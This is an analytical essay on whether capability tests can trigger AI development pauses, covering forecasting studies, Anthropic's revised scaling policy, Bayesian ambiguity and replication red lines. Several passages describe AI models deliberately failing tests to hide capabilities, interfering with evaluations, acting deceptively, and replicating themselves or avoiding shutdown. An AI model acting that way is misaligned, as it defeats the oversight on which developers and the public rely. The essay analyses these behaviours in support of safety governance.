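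The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting) reviewed Righetti's work. Their median estimates were close to his, at 0.1% without the AI capabilities and 0.6% with them. But if the developers used the reviewers' figures, the capability threshold would rise from about 4 points to 8, and the trigger would rise from three extra successes to nine. If they kept Righetti's figures but tolerated 1% instead of 0.5%, the trigger would be 13 extra successes.

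Righetti's ranges are so wide that the exercise is pointless at either end. If the existing risk is 1.4%, the world is already over the limit and no capability test can bring it back under. If the risk with AI help is only 0.15%, the low end of that range, even a 10-point rise in the share of graduates able to do the task would keep the risk well under the limit. Campos is right that a number of extra successes implies a probability of harm, but working out which probability takes a series of estimates. A developer that wanted a looser trigger could change several of them without anyone being able to prove it wrong. For example, it could double the permitted difference between the groups, before the allowance for chance, by assuming that only a quarter of those who pass the trial could do the real task.

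### Agreeing on a line for different reasons

Koessler and colleagues share this doubt. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, partly because companies held to a firm limit have an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates could play a larger part if they improve.

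Campos answers that nuclear engineers once had the same problem. Serious accidents were too rare to show how often reactors would fail, so people could believe what they liked about the risk until the industry learned to estimate it from the ways a reactor can break down. American regulators now require designs with no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million years. But Campos also says that these estimates depend on understanding how reactors work and fail, and that nobody understands AI models nearly as well. AI risk estimates may improve with practice, but that is not a reason to trust the current ones.

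Some of the difficulty may lie in using a single probability at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. The range reflects ignorance about the die, and CSET argues that ignorance is also the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk. It recommends reporting separate figures for what the evidence supports and what it leaves open. For a capability threshold, a developer that waits until tests rule the ability in is using the lower figure, and one that acts because it can't rule the ability out is using the higher one. Choosing between them is again a decision about how much risk to take.

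Another reply accepts that every threshold implies a risk but denies that the signatories have to agree on what that risk is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have applied the idea to AI policy. The conversion above shows how it could work for a pause trigger. A developer that uses Righetti's figures and tolerates a yearly risk of 0.5% would accept a capability threshold of about 4 points. Another that uses the reviewers' lower figures but tolerates only 0.3% would accept the same threshold, because its lower risk estimate offsets its lower tolerance. If the two had to agree on a tolerated risk first, they might never reach the threshold that both would sign.

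So the threshold contains a separate risk estimate for each signatory, which makes the agreement easier to sign but harder to revise. If better screening of DNA orders halved the risk that AI adds, the capability threshold would move from about 4 points to 8 under Righetti's figures and a 0.5% limit. Any change in the existing risk would move the two developers' thresholds by different amounts, and they would have no common calculation for choosing a new one. The agreement also requires each developer to think, for whatever reason, that the result is dangerous enough to justify stopping.

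### What one finding means to sceptics and to the worried

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested something close to that requirement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people who thought AI unlikely to cause human extinction by 2100 and 11 who were seriously worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

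The participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, both groups could state the other side's main arguments well. The median sceptic still put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The study's definition of existential catastrophe covered human extinction and a collapse in population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

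The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and researchers suggested about 250, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. For each question, they estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues used the participants' other estimates to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

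The question that reduced expected disagreement the most was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best for the typical pair was whether the computing power needed to match the best performance in a major field of AI would fall about a hundredfold within one month. The table gives each group's median probability of catastrophe after a yes and after a no, for those two questions and two others.

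| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.0% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
| The computing power needed for leading performance falls a hundredfold in a month | 0.30% | 0.10% | 32% | 23.1% |
| A developer disables a system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 0.20% | 0.12% | 30% | 17.8% |
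| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 0.10% | 17% | 23.4% |

The two groups would still disagree about the risk after the evaluator's finding. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold but would still be a twenty-fifth of the concerned group's. The groups also sometimes move in opposite directions. In the longer forecasts, two deadly events would raise the sceptics' estimate and lower the concerned group's, though in the quick version the concerned group's estimate rose to 37%.

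The evaluator's finding explained little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael, whose forecasts started 22.7 percentage points apart. If the evaluator found the abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, with Yael's estimate rising to 30.5% and Blake's hardly changing, at 0.22%. If the evaluator didn't find them, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The researchers weighted the two outcomes by how likely the pair considered them and calculated that learning the result would close about 5% of the gap. Most of this expected agreement came from concerned participants lowering their forecasts if the evaluator found nothing, but a pause trigger requires agreement about what to do if the evaluator finds something.

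However, a trigger doesn't require equal estimates. It only requires that each group's conditional risk be above the cut-off in the earlier example, which is the loss from a halt divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If that ratio were 0.5%, the evaluator's finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from below the cut-off to above it. The concerned group's estimate would be far above it either way, so its members could sign too, but they would have wanted to stop already. If the ratio were above 1%, the median sceptic would refuse to sign. If it were below 0.1%, the sceptic's own forecast would justify a halt today, provided that a halt would work. The study did not measure what either group would give up to avoid a catastrophe, but one sceptic said that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high".

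The figures also differ from conditional risk as defined here, which assumes that development continues without new safeguards. Most participants seem to have forecast what they actually expected to happen, including how governments and companies would react to the finding. Two concerned participants said the finding would make them less worried, one of them because it would show that evaluators were doing their job well. Their estimates might have been higher if they had assumed no new safeguards. Participants may also have imagined different findings. One sceptic, James, pointed out that a model might have the three abilities "in a very weak" form, or have them without harming anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may picture a more alarming result than people who don't, even when they read the same question. Agreeing on an exact test beforehand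 would leave less room for such differences.

Groups of 11 also produce unstable medians. When participants spent about ten minutes on nearly the same question about the evaluator, the median estimate if the answer was yes was 0.25% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. After an hour on the longer version, the medians were 1.0% and 25%. With the earlier cut-off of 0.5%, the sceptics would have refused to sign based on their first forecast and agreed based on their second.

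### A narrower and nearer harm

A later study found more agreement about biology. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then to revise their estimates for different AI test results. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of the ability to troubleshoot experiments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The generalists' results were similar.

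This is closer to what METR's argument requires, because both groups considered a specific test result and thought it would make the danger several times greater. Most participants expected a model to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. As in the earlier example, this error in timing alone wouldn't undermine an agreement to stop. The study is a weaker test of the argument in another way, because its two groups weren't chosen for their opposing views on AI, and similar medians can hide large differences between individuals.

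The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, slightly below the 1.5% they gave for a good result on the virology test. The test measures something much further from the harm, so a consistent forecaster might have ranked them the other way round, and it is unclear what the experts were responding to. The difference may be statistical noise, but a halt that depended on such figures would need forecasters who could distinguish a good score on a written test from a demonstrated ability.

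In the same study, safeguards almost eliminated the added risk. The estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. People who agree that a result is dangerous may therefore agree more readily on safeguards than on a halt.

Forecasters later considered Active Site's controlled trial of laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, they thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would be accompanied by a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the yearly risk started at 0.3%, the median expert's estimate in the first study, it would rise to 0.6%. Whether that justifies a pause depends on the risk limit, which can't be determined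 from the trial.

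## The case that test results are too ambiguous to bind a developer

Anthropic has the longest experience of applying capability thresholds to its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. One of its main reasons was that test results had proved hard to interpret.

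Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected its thresholds to create agreement about risk. It planned to apply the required safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, and to use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. But it found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so those tests could no longer rule out the danger, but passing them was not enough to show that the models were dangerous. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but concluded that its own uncertainty gave others little reason to do the same.

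Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher thresholds alone. For the second, it cited the research organisation RAND, which says its highest security level is "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions. By Anthropic's account, ambiguity had until then led it to add safeguards, and it gave up the pause only when it considered ambiguity together with these two reasons.

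Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, puts more weight on the long period when a developer can no longer make the case that a model is safe but can't yet argue convincingly that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this period for biological risks in May 2025, and was still in it more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. He expects that a company that paused alone during this period would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

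### One result and two starting beliefs

Two developers can agree completely about how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about what it shows. Suppose a model passes a test, and a pass is five times likelier if the model has the dangerous capability than if it lacks it. By Bayes' rule, each developer should multiply its odds by five:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × 5

Two developers can both update correctly on the same test result and still disagree about the risk. Here the result multiplies each developer's odds by five. A worried developer that began at 30% sees its odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, a probability of 68%. A sceptical developer that began at 2% sees its odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, or about 9%.

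Suppose both developers have promised to halt if the capability is present. Nobody can observe a capability directly, so they have to decide how probable it must be before they halt. If the standard is "more likely than not", the worried developer halts and the sceptical one continues, and each believes it has kept its promise. If they had instead promised to halt when a model passes this test, both would have to halt, because both can see that it passed.

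Much stronger evidence would eventually lead both developers to the same decision under the first rule. The worried developer's estimate passes 50% once a result is about 2.3 times as likely with the capability as without it, while the sceptical developer needs a factor of 49. Any result in between leads them to different decisions, which is one way to understand what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

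Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. Three independent passes would bring the sceptical developer's estimate to 72% and the worried developer's to 98%. However, three written tests may all leave out the same practical difficulty, in which case the second and third add little. A longer and more realistic trial would be more informative, but Anthropic found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

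Naming a result settles when to halt, but the sceptical developer will sign only if it thinks the rule is worthwhile. Suppose it believes that the capability brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and that there is little danger without it. Its conditional risk after a pass is then about 0.9%, just below the 1% cut-off in the earlier example, so it would refuse. Raising its estimate of the chance of catastrophe given the capability to 12% would put the conditional risk above the cut-off, and it would accept.

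### Pressure on the people who judge the result

When a rule refers to a capability, the developer's own staff usually decide whether the model has it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders, while preparing for the company's higher thresholds, thought models might well cross them within two years. These thresholds covered help to state weapons programmes and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required defences in that time without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been very damaging to Anthropic and, in his view, of little use to the public. He felt strong pressure to find that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund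 note that an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed could also give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

After the pass, the worried developer puts the probability that the model has the capability at 68%. A small change of mind would bring that below 50%. The developer would only have to decide that a pass was 2.2 times as likely with the capability as without it, instead of five times, or that it should have started from 16% instead of 30%. Outsiders can check neither figure, and an honest analyst might make either revision for good reasons.

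A decision from the same month shows how much can depend on judgment. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy changes that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Because of that doubt, it published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. This doesn't establish that commercial pressure affected the finding. But if crossing the threshold had required a halt, the company would have had to base a very expensive decision on assessments it was uneasy about.

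### What it costs to name a score

A promise tied to a particular score leaves less to argue about afterwards, but developers must choose the test before they know much about the models they will use it on. Anthropic's first policy specified some of its tests in advance, and within a year the company had replaced the specified autonomy tasks with ones it considered better. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without these techniques, a model could score below a pass mark that it was able to reach.

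A named test can also be a poor proxy for danger. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed an early level of ability to survive and replicate without human help. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company decided this level did not justify them. Reaching it would now lead only to more testing and faster preparation. A halt tied to the old level would have stopped work over an ability that Anthropic no longer considered dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. But when a company changes its own threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment.

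The original policy tried to allow for error by requiring tests to give warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in the same revision because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large this buffer should be. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the buffer.

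Developers may also find ways to lower a model's score without removing the capability being tested. Suppose that 90% of models with the capability pass the test, along with 18% of models without it, which gives the factor of five. A fail then lowers the worried developer's estimate that the model has the capability from 30% to just under 5%. If developers can make half of the capable models that would have passed fail instead, only 45% of capable models pass. A fail then lowers the estimate only to 22%, so the test has lost most of its power to reassure. Karnofsky has a related worry that staff who must carry out a safety rule they consider unreasonable will work to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose.

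Developers could reduce these problems by giving each named test an expiry date and agreeing beforehand how to replace it. They would then argue about the next test before knowing which models would pass it, when it is easier to be impartial.

### What replaced the pause commitment

Version 3 separates what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic recommends that all developers reach roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the threat.

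The industry-wide recommendations call for developers to make a strong argument that the danger is under control, but don't specify which tests would prove it. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would like third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

The second replacement is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February of developing an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that would match everything outside participants found through its reward programme. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said it had moderate confidence of success, and reported finishing on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic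 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a later goal, a policy framework on the speed of AI development. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets such goals on time, but missing one does not stop a model.

Karnofsky expects the roadmap to put more useful pressure on staff than distant thresholds did. The old policy worked well when the target was difficult but possible. To meet the policy's requirements on biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. He believes the company's models would not have become as hard to misuse without such a policy. But the next level of safeguards seemed so far out of reach that preparing for it came to feel less urgent.

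The third replacement is a Risk Report every three to six months. It must assess overall risk, cover certain models that only Anthropic's staff use, and explain whether the benefits justify the danger. The company must also acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to it because of rivals' models. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model has undetected aims its developers did not intend, is "very unlikely" in the models it covers.

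That is a risk estimate expressed in words, and METR's 2023 proposal was meant to spare developers from having to agree on such estimates. Under version 3, Anthropic decides whether to continue based on its own estimate, and others can read the reasoning and object. thezvi records in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Publication can evidently produce some agreement, but agreement will be harder to reach when METR thinks a report understates the danger.

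Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the general commitment to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose directors but is separate from the board, the power to request an outside review. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 again changed the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

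### The clause on rivals

The old commitment always had an exception based on rivals' actions, which broadened over time. Williams and Freund trace it to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version did not require an emergency. According to the text thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including its own part in it, and press the US government to regulate.

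Version 3 reverses the default. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and no strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's precautions are weaker. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

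In biology under the old policy, doubt about Anthropic's own model led to more safeguards, whereas under the new clauses, doubt about other companies' models frees Anthropic from having to delay. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. Both promises to delay also apply only if Anthropic judges a model "highly capable", meaning that the model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Some of the pressure that Karnofsky described therefore remains, though in the many cases where rivals are close behind, Anthropic could admit the capability without having to halt.

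### People who had relied on the promise

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought a real pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They compared three courses: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and then using the exception, and openly abandoning the promise. They preferred open abandonment, partly because the exception would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Their remaining complaint was that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

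The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep the promise than to break it later, but he still considered it a broken promise on which people had relied. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and rebuked him for doubting it. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said that Anthropic employees had assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others said that such assurances had helped Anthropic recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation.

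Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose reply thezvi reproduces, conceded part of this criticism. He thought the early text and many staff statements, including his own, had shown poor judgment in making the policy sound more binding than it was. He also defended the experiment, arguing that setting exact thresholds years ahead had proved extremely hard and that it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law. This answers the charge that the original design was foolish, but not that people made decisions based on it.

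Other critics objected to judging the promise by whether a pause would be useful when the time came, because a firm promise to stop might have changed what rivals did. The threat of nuclear retaliation may likewise prevent an attack, even though a nuclear power gains nothing by retaliating after one. Karnofsky answers that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. The exception for rivals had also weakened any deterrent, since competitors could see that Anthropic might follow if they pressed ahead without safeguards.

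Chris Painter of METR warned that under the replacement, with no fixed point at which a capability halts development, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. This could happen if each Risk Report found slightly more risk than the last.

thezvi promised to admit that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. On 30 November 2026 the company halted the general release of new advanced models and put off early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that no incident or credible concern about one lay behind the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called pausing AI development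 "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay is evidence that a developer may slow down at some cost without a trigger. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do after a bad result, because the condition for stopping altogether is a change in the company's beliefs and not an observation that others could check.

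### Whether to act on doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out the capability in biology, so it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. An agreement could use the same principle for a halt, for example by requiring one unless the model is less than 5% likely to have the capability. The table applies three rules to the two developers described earlier, using the test that 90% of capable models and 18% of other models pass.

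| | Worried, after a pass | Sceptical, after a pass | Worried, after a fail | Sceptical, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the capability | 68% | 9% | Just under 5% | 0.2% |
| Halt if the capability is more likely than not | Halt | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Halt unless the capability is less than 5% likely | Halt | Halt | Continue | Continue |
| Halt on a pass | Halt | Halt | Continue | Continue |

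With these figures, a rule based on doubt produces the same agreement as a rule based on the score, and it lets the developers change the test without rewriting the rule. But the agreement depends on their starting estimates. A sceptic that began at 1% would reach only 4.8% after a pass and would continue. A worried developer that began at 40% would still be at 7.5% after a fail and would halt.

Requiring action in cases of doubt also produces many false alarms. The sceptical developer expects a model to pass about 19% of the time and believes that nine in ten models that pass would lack the capability. Whether it can tolerate so many false alarms depends on what it has to do after a pass. Suppose again that a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, the capability brings a 10% chance of one, and the precaution would prevent it.

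- A safeguard that costs 0.1 units is worth adopting if the capability is more than 1% likely. Both developers would adopt it even before the test.
- A halt that costs 1 unit is worthwhile above 10%. The worried developer would halt after a pass, and the sceptical one, at 9%, would narrowly refuse.
- A halt that costs 5 units, perhaps because it lasts for years, is worthwhile only above 50%. The worried developer would still accept it at 68%.

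If rivals kept going and the 1-unit halt removed only a fifth of the danger, the bar for that halt would also rise from 10% to 50%. Ambiguous evidence can therefore justify a less burdensome safeguard long before it justifies stopping alone. Anthropic's actions fit this view better than the claim that ambiguous results cannot bind a developer at all. The company acted on uncertain results when the safeguards were manageable, and withdrew its promise when it expected the next safeguards to require a long halt that others would not join.

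A joint halt would again reduce the evidence needed to justify stopping, but the developers would need a way to end it. If they had stopped in May 2025 because nobody could rule out the biological danger, and had agreed to resume only when somebody could, they would still have been waiting in February 2026. An agreement to stop when in doubt therefore has to let developers resume once they have adequate safeguards, even if they are still unsure whether the model has the dangerous capability. At the higher thresholds, Anthropic does not yet know how to build those safeguards.

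## The case for slowing down without waiting for a test result

Under every rule considered so far, development continues until a test gives a warning. Some people would instead halt development now, or let a developer continue only after it had shown that its next step was safe. Others would keep building AI but fix how long the work takes, whatever the tests find.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, is among those calling for an international halt. Supporters of a halt have drafted an agreement, with a plan for reaching it in stages and ways to locate and monitor existing AI chips. They think the dangers could justify slowing or stopping progress for decades. A sceptical developer would have to accept far more under this proposal than under a pause triggered by a test result, so supporters need to show why waiting for the result is not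 good enough.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do so, unless it merely recalled the answer. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers gave it poor tools or that it failed on purpose. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI therefore argued in 2024 that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, and can assess some risks of misuse if the testers work hard enough. They argued that tests cannot set an upper bound, reliably forecast what later models will do, or robustly assess AI systems that act on their own. People who accept this want developers to have to prove that their models are safe, and they would not count a model's repeated failures at dangerous tasks as proof.

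The claim about upper bounds is too strong for weak models, because a model's failure on an easy test, such as Karnofsky's textbook questions about pathogens, can rule a capability out. But as models improve, they pass the easy tests, which then can't rule the capability out. Anthropic's models had reached this point in biology by 2025.

Harder tests can give only limited reassurance if a model might fail them deliberately. The worried developer from the earlier example starts at a 30% probability that a model has the capability. Suppose that models without it always fail a test, and that models with it fail one time in ten. If the model fails three tests whose errors are independent, the developer's estimate falls to about 0.04%. But if 2% of capable models would recognise every test and fail it deliberately, the estimate can't fall below about 0.85%, however many tests the model fails.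 If one capable model in five would do this, the estimate can't fall below about 8%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk people will tolerate. If the capability brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and a model that has it is 2% likely to hide it, the remaining risk is about 0.09%, just under the 0.1% that Campos gave as an example of a limit. If the model is 20% likely to hide it, the remaining risk is about 0.8%. So the argument that tests can't show safety depends heavily on how likely a model is to hide what it can do.

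In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue, two people disagree about whether to rely on safety tests. One feared that a company would earn permission to continue by optimising for some arbitrary safety benchmark, and doubted that anyone could design a benchmark that would withstand billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure and much smarter AI systems. The other thought testers could tell when the chance of an existential catastrophe from a given model passed 1%, though 0.1% might be harder. Because models might interfere with their own tests, this participant would check whether they are able to, which is probably easier than preventing it.

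They did agree that tests for deciding when a developer may move forward are very tricky to design. A pause trigger can stop development with a test of danger and needs evidence of safety only when the developer wants to resume, while a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer needs that evidence from the start. The participant who was more hopeful about tests also thought that a good positive argument for safety, based on understanding a model's internal workings, was quite unlikely within five years, and that demanding one would therefore come close to a ban. Until research into models' internal workings succeeds, demanding proof may differ little in practice from halting now.

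Tests may also reveal a danger too late. The hopeful participant's claim about 1% assumed that developers would scale up in small steps, each about a quarter of the gap between GPT generations, and test after each one. But developers now probably make more progress between tests. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer that still tested at last year's intervals would now take steps about twice as large. It could test twice as often, but the longer and more realistic trials already finish after newer models have arrived.

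### Lines that people might have drawn in 2020

Under one 2025 proposal, developers would act as though they had written if-then commitments several years earlier, and would now do whatever they would have promised. Someone writing such a commitment in 2020 might have chosen to pause if an AI system behaved in a way that looked deceptive, or pretended to share its developers' aims. Supporters say that models have since done these things or come very close. Nobody knows which safeguards a person writing in 2020 would have demanded, so supporters want companies to pause at least until safety researchers agree on what is needed and developers have put it in place. They don't think it matters much whether a model has strictly met each condition, because they would pause when a system looks potentially dangerous.

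The weakness of this argument is that it relies on hindsight. Anyone choosing the conditions today can pick only those that models have already met. The main reason for making promises before the result was to record what developers thought when they had little at stake. An imagined promise from 2020 can't provide that record, and a sceptical developer can say that it would never have signed.

Such a developer can also point out that people have learned something since 2020, because models have behaved deceptively in tests and no catastrophe has followed. This is evidence, but it may be weak. Suppose someone in 2020 thought it equally likely that such models bring a 20% chance of catastrophe each year or almost none. After two years without a catastrophe, the probability of the 20% figure falls from 50% to 39%, and the estimated yearly risk falls from 10% to about 8%. If the danger comes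 only with more capable models, those two years would be even weaker evidence.

Karnofsky (2024) offers a better answer in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, comparing early commitments to the first version of a product, released to find out what is wrong with it. He thought mature research on AI risk could easily take decades, and that developers could act sooner by trying out vague and poorly justified commitments and then revising them. On this view, a developer should have revised a condition from 2020 that no longer looks alarming. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions they list. That would distinguish learning from backsliding better than just checking whether a framework changed, but only if a company explains what it learned, and does so before it needs the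 looser rule.

The condition for ending the pause is a separate difficulty. Safety researchers might take many years to agree on which safeguards are sufficient, and the pause would last until they did.

The proposal usefully raises doubts about the lines people are drawing now. If a result that would have seemed shocking in 2020 looks ordinary once it arrives, the same may happen to a result that seems shocking today. The more sceptical participant in the 2023 dialogue predicted plenty of evidence within a few years that AI systems were not aligned with their developers, and complained that people rarely had an answer when asked what they would do about it. The other suggested that employees of AI companies write down the conditions under which they would loudly resign, so that they would notice if their standards slipped. These would be real records made by people who did not yet know the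 result, unlike the imagined promises of 2020.

### The red line on replication

One real line to examine comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In March 2024 the group issued a statement in Beijing listing several things that no AI system should be able to do, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement bound no developer, but the scientists wrote it before they knew which models would come near the line, so hindsight could not have influenced the wording.

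In December of that year, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two openly available models had crossed it. Each had produced separate working copies of itself in at least half of its trials. A year later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that success rates on the component tasks of replication had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

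These findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. A model that copies itself on a computer supplied by researchers has done what the Beijing statement literally describes, if one ignores the researchers' part in arranging it. Most people worry about a model that obtains its own computers, keeps itself running and resists attempts to remove it. The British finding concerns how far models had come towards doing that. Two people could therefore accept both findings and still disagree about whether to halt, one citing the statement's wording in favour and the other citing its purpose against.

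A model's success rate on component tasks is also a poor guide to its success on the whole task. Suppose that replication in the real world took ten steps and that a model managed each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete all ten in about 0.6% of attempts, compared with about 60% if it managed each step 95% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a model might be able to retry the ones it failed, but the example shows how a moderate improvement on the parts could produce a hundredfold improvement on the whole. A trigger tied to the whole task could therefore give very little warning, while one tied to the parts would give more but would also halt some models that could not yet replicate outside a laboratory.

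The replication trigger suggested in 2023, which required 80% reliability on 80% of the subtasks, was of this second kind. A model that just met it would have an average success rate of at least 64% (80% of 80%), so a figure of "over 60%" would be close to the trigger without showing whether any model had reached it. The figure would also have come from different tasks. Naming the tasks and the required score would again have left much less to argue about than the sentence agreed in Beijing.

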